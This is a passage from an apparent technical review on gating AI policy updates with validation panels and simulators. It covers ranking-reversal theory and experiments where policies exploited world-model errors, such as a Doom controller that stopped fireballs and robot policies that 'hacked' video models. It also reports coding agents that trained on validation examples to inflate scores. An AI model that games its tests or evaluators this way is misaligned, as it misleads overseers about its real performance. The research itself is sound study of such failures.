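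Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of successful strategies. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but it usually ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning rate and a batch size. If a few words can describe the strategy, it can't contain much information about individual validation examples.

They tested this at 41 points where the first agent had found a new best model. At each point, they asked another agent to compress the strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent received this note and the training data, but neither the validation set nor the original code. At 38 of the 41 points, its model came within 5% of the original validation score or beat it. Agents given an empty note only matched the first agent's starting level, so the notes did contain what the first agent had learned.

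The same agents overfitted badly when the researchers let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For some tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels that rewarded memorisation. In these tests, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The agents had generally found that training on the validation examples was the quickest way to raise the validation score.

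The researchers used the same reproduction test to detect these cases, this time with notes of up to 128 tokens. A memorised set of answers is too long for such a note, and the fresh agent has no validation examples to memorise. The test flagged a checkpoint when the first agent's validation score was more than 5% better than the fresh agent's. It flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

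That result is less impressive than it sounds, because training on the answers is about the easiest form of overfitting to detect. A policy that gained two or three points by fitting its test would go undetected at both thresholds, and a gain that size can decide a release. Bertran and colleagues note that they didn't try to model every subtle kind of overuse. More relevant to a simulator gate are their ordinary runs, which suggest that reuse does little harm when the test has thousands of cases and the agents can't see them.

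### Gates with small panels

Running a coding agent or a robot simulator takes much longer than classifying an image, so developers may have time to run only a few dozen test cases. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies VALVE, a gate with a test set this small. VALVE controls what a coding agent may add to its written memory while the underlying language model stays the same.

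The agent works through about 1,000 repair tasks in one software project, trying each one three times. When some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, it compares them and proposes a few lessons. One lesson was to inspect the whole commit that introduced a bug instead of fixing only the first visible mistake. The gate then runs the agent on a panel of 50 other tasks, with and without the new lessons, three times each. It accepts the lessons only if the success rate rises by at least 2 percentage points. The gate uses the same 50 tasks to test every later proposal.

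The required margin also limits how many changes the gate can accept. Each accepted version's panel score becomes the score to beat, so every acceptance raises that score by at least 2 points. A run that starts at 60% can therefore have at most 20 acceptances, and no run can have more than 50. This limit holds however the agent produces its proposals, but it guarantees only that the gate will eventually stop accepting changes, and the accepted ones could still be bad. In the experiments, no run had more than seven acceptances.

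Li, Hao and colleagues checked the results on 100 separate tasks per project, with four projects and three language models.

| | Success rate at the start | Success rate at the end | Average fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 63.9% | 64.9% | 6.1 points |
| VALVE | 63.9% | 78.9% | 1.5 points |

In all twelve combinations of model and project, the gated agent's final score was higher than both its starting score and the ungated agent's final score. The contrast was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at an average of 75.2% and ended at 94.8% with the gate and 68.7% without it. The ungated agents accumulated about eleven times as many lessons. Most of these probably didn't help, since the average proposal lowered the panel score by 0.6 points. A competing method that used the same number of validation tasks reached 71.1%, so the 50 extra tasks can't explain the whole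 gain. The gate increased the average run time from 51 hours to 122.

These results show that a gate with a small, reused panel can be much better than no gate, but they don't provide a guarantee for each accepted change. Li, Hao and colleagues derived such a guarantee by counting histories, much as Bertran and colleagues did. To ensure that no accepted change lowers performance by more than 10 points, they would have needed 136 panel tasks for a run with up to seven acceptances, and 81 even for a run with three. From the variation they measured, the standard error of a comparison on 50 tasks is about 2.2 points, so a useless change could clear the 2-point margin by luck fairly often. The changes that passed usually cleared it comfortably, and the smallest accepted gain in a run averaged 5.8 points.

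Other small panels have done worse. Hu and Tang ran an optimiser that rewrites a language model's instructions and selects among the rewrites by their scores on a validation set. In a task of sorting bank customers' messages, the selected versions appeared to gain 5 points on 16 validation messages but were 1.6 points worse than the original on separate messages, an overstatement of 6.6 points. With 256 validation messages the overstatement fell to 2.4 points, though there were too few runs to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

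Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared a simple gate, which accepted any change with a higher validation score, with a statistical one. Across three benchmarks and two language models, an average of 46% of the changes that the simple gate accepted were not real improvements, compared with 3% for the statistical gate. The statistical gate requires more evidence when it reuses cases from earlier rounds. But its users must assume a limit on how much reuse inflates the scores, and its guarantee doesn't hold if they set that limit too low.

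Wrongly accepting some changes doesn't always lead to a bad final result. Sun and colleagues ran 200 rounds in which a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types, and every change was scored on the same 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs, a gate that took the best-scoring change accepted 75 changes, nearly a fifth of its total, that brought no improvement on separate data. Their own gate accepted no such changes. The final programs from the two gates improved almost equally, by 7.04 and 7.02 points, and the reused examples overstated the first gate's gain by only 0.43 points. Most of the mistaken changes must have been nearly harmless, but in a robot a single harmful change could matter more than the average.

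### Years of reuse in image recognition and trading

Adaptive reuse of test sets has been tried longest in image recognition, where researchers tuned their classifiers for years on the same two test sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were less accurate on the new photographs, but those that did best on the old sets were generally still ahead, and on CIFAR-10 the best models' lead over older ones even grew. Although the drop in accuracy looks like overfitting to the old photographs, a lead that came from overfitting should have shrunk on the new ones.

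Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 to small differences between the old and new photographs. They found no more overfitting on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, though they had expected more because experiments on CIFAR-10's small images take little compute and researchers had probably tuned on that dataset more.

Evidence from prediction contests is similar. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and, according to a summary by Bertran and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores usually rise and fall together, although the gap between them is large in some contests.

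Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason is that researchers who only check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. That protection may be weaker when the test is small and there are very many attempts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes score reporting as slowly leaking information about the test, and gives the example of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest for AI systems. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

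The evidence from trading strategies is much less reassuring. Developers test a strategy with a backtest, which acts as a simulator by running the strategy on past prices. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that high backtested performance is easy to reach by trying relatively few variants, and adds that analysts rarely report how many they tried. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 strategies, covering 2010 to 2015, with the strategies' performance from June 2015 to February 2016. According to LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, individual backtest measures explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in later results, and for annual returns the correlation was negative.

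Overfitting to past prices is one likely cause, but this comparison can't isolate it. Less than a year of returns is very noisy, so even sound strategies would have been hard to rank. Markets also change, and a strategy that suited the early 2010s may have stopped working regardless of how often its author backtested it. Recht and colleagues could collect new photographs that closely resembled the old ones, but traders can't draw a fresh sample of the years 2010 to 2015. A simulator gate has the same problem as the traders' backtests, because the policies that pass it will run in an environment that differs from the test.

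### Fresh cases from the same simulator

The guarantees of the Ladder, the one-bit gate and VALVE all concern fresh cases from the same source as the test cases. For a simulator gate, that means more episodes in the same simulator, so the guarantees limit the gap between a policy's test score and its simulated value, but not the simulator error.

Suppose the warehouse developers adopt the one-bit gate with 5,000 fixed deliveries, and policy B, which brakes late, becomes the seventh accepted improvement with a score of 85%. The bound correctly places B's simulated value between 80.3% and 89.7%. But B completes 70% of deliveries on the real floor, which has less grip than the simulated one, and the developers would not discover this difference however many new deliveries they simulated.

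The reproduction test would miss this too. It catches gains that are too detailed to describe in a short note, but this one can be described in two words, "brake later". A new developer given that note would build another late-braking policy that scored just as well in the same simulator.

Developers can easily avoid adaptive reuse of particular episodes by generating new random deliveries for each candidate, so nobody can tune a policy to them in advance. But they are still reusing the simulator, and each verdict helps them fit the next policy to its floor. If they count the whole simulator as one test case, *n* in the formula is 1, however many deliveries they run. The margin at the first improvement is then 168 points on a 100-point scale. Adding simulators would reduce the margin, but the bound would then apply to the average simulated floor, which could still have more grip than the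 real one.

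## When a simulator ranks the worse policy higher

A simulator that models the floor incorrectly would still be good enough for choosing between policies if it always ranked them correctly. But the warehouse simulator ranks policy B, which brakes late, above policy A, which does better on the real floor. This is called a ranking reversal. Making the simulator more accurate is unlikely to remove every reversal. According to a theorem from 2026, nearly every imperfect simulator has some, although they may be tiny and nobody may ever come across them.

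### Transition models and the definition of exploitation

A simulator is built around a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The real environment has transition probabilities too, though nobody knows them exactly. In the warehouse, a state might include the robot's position, speed and load. If the robot brakes hard two metres from a shelf, it might have a 99% chance of stopping in time in the simulator and a 90% chance on the real floor.

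The theory scores a policy by adding up its rewards, weighting a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to ending each run with probability 1 − γ after every step, so a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average, called the effective horizon, is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a simulator's transition model and the real one exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

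real value of π > real value of π′, and simulated value of π′ > simulated value of π

This definition concerns only the order of the policies. Hickok's simulator overestimated all five robot-arm policies but ranked them correctly, so on the measured results it wasn't exploitable for those five. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also recommends judging learned simulators partly by whether they preserve policy rankings. The definition is weaker than the word "exploitable" suggests, because one reversed pair is enough to meet it, even if no policy has ever scored well by relying on the simulator's errors.

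### Why reversals are so hard to avoid

The simplest argument uses policies that can choose at random at the start of each run. Suppose the simulator and reality agree on which policy is best and which is worst. Developers can build a mixture of any value in between by running the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Now take a third policy, C. In simulation it is as good as a mixture that uses the best policy 60% of the time, and in reality it is as good as a 50% mixture. A 55% mixture is then worse than C in simulation and better than C in reality. Avoiding all such reversals would require every policy to match the same mixture in both, and the two orderings would then be identical. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first used this argument for errors in the reward, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

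Most controllers follow the same rule throughout a run, so they can't use such a coin toss. For these policies, Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare slopes. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes early with probability *p* at the ramp and *q* at the door, and small changes have these effects, in percentage points:

| Change | Effect on simulated value | Effect on real value |
|---|---|---|
| Raise *p* by one point | +0.03 | +0.01 |
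| Raise *q* by one point | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Raise *p* by one point and lower *q* by two | +0.01 | −0.05 |

Early braking helps in both simulation and reality. The two differ only in how much it helps, but that difference is enough to reverse the ranking of the policies.

The slopes in each column form a gradient, which points in the direction of fastest improvement. Wherever the simulated and real gradients point in different directions, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. Such a step exists somewhere unless one of the transition models gives every policy the same value and so can't rank them, or the two gradients point the same way at every policy. In the second case, any step that improves one value also improves the other, so the two orderings are identical.

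The theorem covers every set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two transition models always produce a reversal unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof also has to rule out a simulator that ranks policies correctly in one region and incorrectly in another. It does this by showing that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions are parallel throughout a small region, they are parallel everywhere. A disagreement anywhere therefore implies reversals in every region, however small.

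This is why it doesn't help to consider only good policies. The policies within a small margin of the best one include an open subset, because a slight change to a policy changes its value only slightly. Nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose their most likely action at least 99% of the time, also include an open subset.

Restricting the candidates to policies within 2 points of the best real value would limit the loss from any reversal to 2 points. But developers know only which policies are near the top in simulation, and policies with similar simulated values may have very different real ones.

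### The safe horizon

Since many reversals are too small to matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a relaxed version, in which a reversal counts only if the two policies differ by more than a tolerance ε both in simulation and in reality. A and B are 5 points apart in simulation and 10 in reality, so their reversal counts at any tolerance below 5 points.

Let δ be the simulator's one-step error, which is the largest share of probability that it assigns to wrong next states, over all states and actions. If hard braking stops the robot in time with probability 99% in simulation and 90% in reality, δ is at least 0.09. Suppose also that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the simulator computes rewards correctly. Then no reversal larger than ε exists, on any set of policies, as long as the effective horizon is at most

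*H*(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

For a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for a one-step error of 0.01 and about 33 steps for an error of 0.001.

| One-step error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 0.1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 steps | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 3.7 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | 10.6 steps | 32.6 steps |
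| 0.0001 | 32.2 steps | 101 steps |

A simulator that is ten times as accurate per step allows a horizon only about three times as long.

The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, as an example with two aisles shows. A robot earns a reward of 1 for every step until it gets stuck. The left aisle is always clear, but in the right aisle the robot has a 1% chance per step of getting permanently stuck. The simulator has the aisles swapped. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, always going left is worth 11 in reality and 10 in simulation, while always going right is worth 10 in reality and 11 in simulation. The simulator therefore rates going right better by exactly 1, when it is actually worse by exactly 1. Both gaps are larger at any longer horizon.

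This severity arises partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the total reward grows. A tolerance of 1 is 9% of the highest possible value at 11 steps but 1% at 100. If the developers tolerate reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible value, the same formula gives 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and 112 for an error of 0.001. A relative tolerance is probably more natural for a gate that uses percentages.

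The guarantee is also weaker than it looks for a gate that accepts whichever policy scores higher in simulation. Such a gate accepts a policy with any lead, however small, but the relaxed definition ignores reversals where the simulated gap is small. Within the safe horizon, the simulator's error for each policy is at most ε in either direction, so a policy that wins narrowly in simulation could be up to 2ε worse in reality.

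### How errors compound

The safe horizon comes from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to bound the simulator error of a single policy. Suppose the simulator favors one policy by more than ε, but that policy is actually worse by more than ε. The two policies' errors must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. If the lemma rules out errors that large, it also rules out the reversal.

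With correct rewards and an effective horizon *h*, the original lemma limits the error to

δ × *h* × (*h* − 1)

At each step, a simulated run departs from what would really have happened with probability at most δ, and all its later rewards may then be wrong. A run has about *h* chances to depart, and each departure can affect the rewards at about *h* steps, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the limit. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) derives a similar limit for runs of fixed length *H*, with *H*(*H* − 1)/2 in place of *h*(*h* − 1), and gives an example that comes close to this limit when the one-step error is small.

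Over long horizons the original lemma exaggerates. With a one-step error of 0.01 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, it allows an error of 9,990, although no policy can be worth more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the reason. The usual proof lets a fresh share of probability go astray at each step, even after all of it has already done so. They instead track how far the simulated and real state probabilities still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after *t* steps. This gives the limit

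*h* − *h* / (1 + (*h* − 1)δ)

which is 909 in the same example. For small errors and short horizons the two formulas nearly agree, and at 11 steps they give 1.0 and 1.1. Lobel and Parr also prove that their limit is the best possible, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes as a reason to change how simulators are trained, using a minimax objective, instead of refining the analysis.

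Even the best possible limit describes only the worst case, and one-step error alone predicts actual reversals poorly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared policies with a single setting in three-state environments, at a horizon of 10 steps. One simulator had a one-step error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while a more accurate one, with an error of 0.64, had a largest reversal of 4.35. The formula's limit was above 8 for both. A third simulator, which mixed the true transition probabilities with 30% uniform noise, ranked all these policies correctly.

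Developers who plan with a simulator can respond to compounding errors by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, drew 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and estimated a transition model of each from limited data. They computed the best policy in each estimated model for various discount factors and evaluated it in the true environment at a horizon of 100 steps. With little data, policies planned with lower discount factors, and so over shorter horizons, did better. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, because fewer policies can be optimal at short horizons. When only the next reward counts, just one of the 1,024 deterministic policies can be optimal, but at long horizons at least 256 can, depending on the transition model.

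A gate can't shorten the time a delivery takes. It could start short simulated runs from states recorded on the real floor, as Janner, Fu and colleagues did for training in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). But such runs don't cover the later consequences of the new policy's own choices.

### Wrong physics and wrong rewards

Reward hacking is the same kind of reversal, but the error is in the score rather than the physics. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it reverses no pair of policies, even though it leaves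 out the kitchen.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a wrong reward could cause any reversal that wrong physics causes, by constructing such a reward. In a perfectly accurate warehouse simulator, each state-action pair would be rewarded according to how much more often B reaches it than A does. B would then outscore A, as it did on the floor with too much grip.

A wrong reward can reverse a ranking in ways that wrong physics can't. Suppose the correct reward gives 1 each time the robot chooses "left", and the wrong one gives 1 each time it chooses "right". The two rewards rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite order. Under the correct reward, "always left" gets the maximum in every environment, so no physics error could cause this reversal. Better physics also can't fix a faulty success check, such as the one that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin.

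The theory also differs for finite sets of policies, the kind a gate compares. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set and true reward, there is another reward function that still distinguishes between some policies but never reverses the true ranking of a pair. It may, for example, give equal scores to two policies that differ slightly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues added a minor condition that the proof needs, and showed that the guarantee does not extend to transition models.

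Their counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward at every step in either state, one earns it in only one state, and one never earns it. Every possible transition model puts these policies in the same order, so reversals are impossible in this task, and no simulator can order the policies differently without reversing any. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that a gate with a few candidates must face reversals. Nobody has yet found general conditions that tell developers when a finite set of policies is safe.

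### What the theorem means for a gate

The proof identifies a reversal from a step that raises one value and lowers the other. A gate compares only one pair, a new policy and an old one, and may well rank them correctly. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Some reversals are harmless because nobody will find the better policy. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, even though its reward would rank such a policy too low.

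In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised wrong rewards with increasing force in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and tracked the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true score ended below a level it had reached earlier. This figure counts drops of any size and depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it can't be applied to simulators. But it shows that optimising an imperfect measure often does no visible harm. Short-sighted agents were less affected, which fits the idea of a safe horizon.

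The theorem also doesn't establish how large a reversal is. The reversal at the ramp and the door loses 0.05 points, while a test of 10,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.4 points. No realistic gate could detect a reversal that small, and it would go unnoticed in a warehouse.

The theorem's assumptions also don't fit most real systems. It covers environments with finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. And it requires policies that can vary in every direction, whereas A and B differ only in braking distance. If a neural network has fewer weights than the environment has separate action probabilities, it can't vary all of those probabilities independently, and the theorem doesn't apply. When the assumptions fail, reversals are still possible but no longer certain.

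Two papers extend the simulation lemma. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version for continuous, deterministic motion, provided that small differences between states don't grow too fast. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, those differences can grow by at most about 1% per step. A robot will exceed that limit when a small difference determines whether it clears a shelf or clips it. *Memphis* (2026) gives a version for a language-model agent that sends messages and makes payments in a simulated world. This version treats the whole history as the state and weights each simulator error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs. The paper doesn't estimate the one-step errors, so it gives no numerical limit for the agent's score.

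In principle, a gate could require a new policy to beat the old one by a margin. Janner and colleagues prove that the new policy is better in reality if its simulated value exceeds the old policy's real value by more than a quantity *C*, which depends on the simulator's one-step error and on how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the simulator's data. With rewards of at most 1, a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.01, *C* is 2.2 for a policy that hasn't changed. If the new policy may act differently 10% of the time, *C* rises to about 51, although no policy can be worth more than 11. Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic. In their measurements, a learned simulator's error grew as the policy changed, but it grew more slowly when the simulator had more training data.

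A margin based on two separate errors is often too strict, because two policies may share much of their error. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive a limit on the difference between the errors. If the simulated lead exceeds this limit, the simulator's ranking is certain to be correct. The limit depends on the real transition probabilities, so developers can't calculate it from the simulator alone.

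Ariq and Ahmad also counted how often a learned model reversed the order in which the physics engine it imitated ranked two policies. They compared 45 policies for each of two tasks, making a simulated cheetah run and making a simulated figure walk. The rank correlations of 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking imply that the learned model reversed about 2% of the 990 pairs in the running task and 10% in the walking task. In the walking task, it reversed 4.4% of pairs from the same training run and 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. A gate that compares a policy with its immediate predecessor may therefore be fairly safe, though in the running task, policies from the same run didn't share more of their error than policies from different runs.

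In the walking task, the normalised gap between the chosen policy and the best one rose from 0.047 to 0.083 as the pool grew from 8 policies to 32, while in the running task it stayed close to zero. After Ariq and Ahmad further trained ten policies per task against the learned model, the policies' average score in the physics engine fell.

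## Experiments in which policies exploited simulator errors

When Ariq and Ahmad trained policies further against a learned model, the policies got somewhat worse in the physics engine that the model imitated. Training inside a simulator can do much more damage than that, producing a policy that gets a nearly perfect simulated score but is useless anywhere else.

Most of these experiments concern world models, which are simulators that a neural network learns from data. Policies have also exploited errors in physics engines. For example, robots trained in one learned to slide along walls. But engineers wrote the rules of a physics engine and can read them, whereas they usually discover a world model's mistakes only when a policy encounters them.

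### A game agent that stopped the fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give an early, clear example in *World Models*. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room, in a scene based on the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The experiment began with recordings of 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use the game so far and the player's moves to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. This second network could then replace the game by producing each new moment in response to the player's moves. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the 1,088 weights of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible in the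 learned game. The controller never played the real game during training.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it go out. No movement has this effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easy to find because the controller's input included the world model's internal memory, which a normal player would never see.

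The world model gives probabilities for several possible next moments, such as one in which a monster shoots and one in which it holds fire, and the simulation draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is, and at a very low temperature the learned game is almost deterministic. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and measured their average survival over 100 runs of the real game.

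| Temperature | Simulated score | Real score | Simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |
| Random moves | – | 210 | – |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the time limit in simulation but did no better than random moves in the real game. Each of the five simulated scores comes from a different version of the simulator, so the differences between the simulated and real rankings aren't strictly ranking reversals. Still, a developer who released the controller with the highest simulated score would have released one of the two that did worst in the real game.

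At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, because the model never switched to the outcome in which a fireball forms. Any controller would have scored almost perfectly, so it could not learn to dodge from this training. The score was misleadingly high, as it was when the controller put out fireballs, but here it needed no trick to get that score.

More randomness helped up to a point. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, with erratic fireballs and occasional deaths for no visible reason, and the controller did better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the learned game was too hard for the controller to learn much. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by running the controllers in the real game. The jump from 196 to 868 is far larger than the noise in 100 runs, but the paper reports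 only one result per temperature, so repeated training might change the order of the three best temperatures.

### A walking robot and recordings without falls

Robots that plan with learned models can also exploit errors in those models. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that chose its movements by predicting video of the results. It lists as a limitation that the planner could exploit inaccuracies in the video model and the reward, which made its performance inconsistent.

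In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a walking robot in much more detail. The robot, ANYmal D, has four legs and twelve motorised joints. A published world model for it, the Robotic World Model, predicts 45 numbers that describe the robot's posture and motion, 50 times per simulated second. Policies learn to walk in simulated runs of 100 steps. Singh rebuilt this simulator from its published code and the only recording its developers had released, 200 seconds of walking. Singh then tested the policies in a separate, purpose-built physics model instead of on the real robot. The developers' own policy fell in 1 of 80 runs in the physics model, so a good policy could at least walk in it.

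Singh then trained three policies, each in a different rebuilt simulator, and all three fell in every one of their 80 physics runs. In their own simulators they earned rewards of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79. A policy trained in the developers' original simulator earned only 2.07 but fell in just 10% of its physics runs. A gate that compared simulated rewards would have ranked the three policies that always fell above the one trained in the original simulator. The rewards may not be strictly comparable, though, because only training in the original simulator subtracted a penalty for uncertain predictions.

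Singh looked for the reasons afterwards. The recording's 10,000 steps contained no fall, so the part of the simulator that predicts falls had no example to learn from. When the failing policies ran in their own simulators, at most one of 512 runs ended in a fall. A policy could therefore make a movement that would topple a real robot and keep collecting reward. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

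The failing policies had also moved far from the recorded walking. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the original simulator. The training task may explain part of this distance, since only 12.8% of the speeds and turning rates the policies had to practise were close to any in the recording.

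This diagnosis is plausible, but the cause is unclear because the simulators differed in several ways. The original had learned from about 750 times as much data as the rebuilt ones, and it used the uncertainty penalty. Policies trained in the original could also walk even though it failed to predict all eight falls of its own policy on which Singh tested it, so a simulator that misses falls doesn't always produce policies that fall.

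Singh tried to supply the missing data by generating 6 million steps in the physics model, a quarter of them with earlier policies, many of which fell often. Simulators trained from scratch on these steps still produced no policy that could walk, but the failure was different. Each simulator contained five predictors, and policy training subtracted a penalty from the reward when they disagreed. In the simulator trained on all 6 million steps, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each run immediately, and its simulated runs shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh attributed part of the failure to two mistakes in training these simulators, so the experiment doesn't settle whether examples of falling would have helped.

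### More accurate predictions and worse policies

Policies trained in the original simulator did walk, so Singh next made small changes to the simulator by fine-tuning copies of it on data from the physics model. Singh chose 18 of these copies and trained two or three policies in each. Each policy's walking score measured how closely it followed the requested speed and direction without falling. The developers' policy scored 0.94 and standing still scored 0.07. Singh counted a copy as failed if at least two of the policies trained in it scored below 0.15.

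All 18 copies predicted the physics model's motion better than the original simulator did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed to produce walking policies, including the three with the lowest one-step error. Twenty small updates at the original learning rate were enough to make a copy fail. Only two copies predicted better than the original 100 steps ahead, the length of the runs in which the policies trained.

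This comparison is better controlled than the diagnosis of the rebuilt simulators, because the copies differ from the original only in their fine-tuning. It shows that a simulator can become more accurate on ordinary walking over short periods but less useful for training. It doesn't show that the policies exploited the copies' errors. Singh doesn't know why they failed. One possibility, which Singh hasn't tested, is that fine-tuning made the five predictors disagree more, so the penalty made walking harder to learn. In that case, the failure would have come from what training rewarded, rather than from policies exploiting wrong physics.

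Singh also chose copies near the point where walking broke down, so 13 out of 18 isn't an estimate of how often fine-tuning does harm. The best predictor of whether a copy would work was how well the developers' policy walked in it, which had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked in the physics model. But this check may only measure how far a copy has moved from the original, and it requires a policy that already works.

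The audit covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh ran no experiments on hardware. Training was also short. Even policies trained in the original simulator fell in about a third of their runs in the main tests, so longer training might change some of the results.

### Robot arms trained in generated video

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a physical robot. Its world model generates video from three camera views to predict what will happen when a robot arm moves. The paper compares a model trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show successful attempts, with one trained on "play", in which the robot handled objects for hours without supervision. The play data included many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

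For each of two tasks, a policy that had learned from at most ten demonstrations trained further by reinforcement learning inside the world model, while another network estimated its progress on the task. The policy was then tested in 20 trials on the real arm. Training in the play model raised real success rates by up to 65%. Training in the demonstration model brought smaller gains and became unstable. The policy began to "hack" the model in cases where the model failed to recognise a failure, and real success fell. Models trained on human data most often erred by showing a success where the real robot had failed, such as a completed grasp when the gripper had missed.

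Yin and colleagues also found that long fine-tuning could keep improving a policy's results in the world model while its real success rate dropped. A small error in an object's depth can change whether an attempt succeeds in the model, and a policy that trains for long enough can specialise in attempts that succeed only there. The effect was strongest when a policy kept returning to the same few situations with high simulated reward.

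Exploitation didn't always do harm, however. In several runs with models trained on human data, policies learned actions that earned a high reward in the model but made no sense in reality, yet these policies often still worked well on the real arm. Yin and colleagues suspect that the policies had also learned useful behaviour, and that the situations that triggered the nonsensical actions never arose in reality. They give no figures for these gains and losses, so it is unclear how often each occurs.

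If there is evidence that a policy exploits the simulator used as a gate, its simulated score is a poor estimate of its real-world performance, but that evidence isn't enough to predict that the policy will fail. With only 20 real trials, the measured success rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so developers could easily miss a moderate drop in performance.

### A planner with little exploitation

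Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found few signs that a system exploited errors in the world model it uses to make short plans. Before every action, the system simulates five possible plans and adjusts them to increase the predicted reward. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and plans again. One version planned 15 steps ahead.

Spieler and Behnke tested this version on a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright. In three training runs, with ten test episodes each, the predicted total reward differed little from the reward the system received. They think this is probably because the plans were short enough. They add that replanning may help, since each new plan starts from the system's actual state and earlier prediction errors don't carry over.

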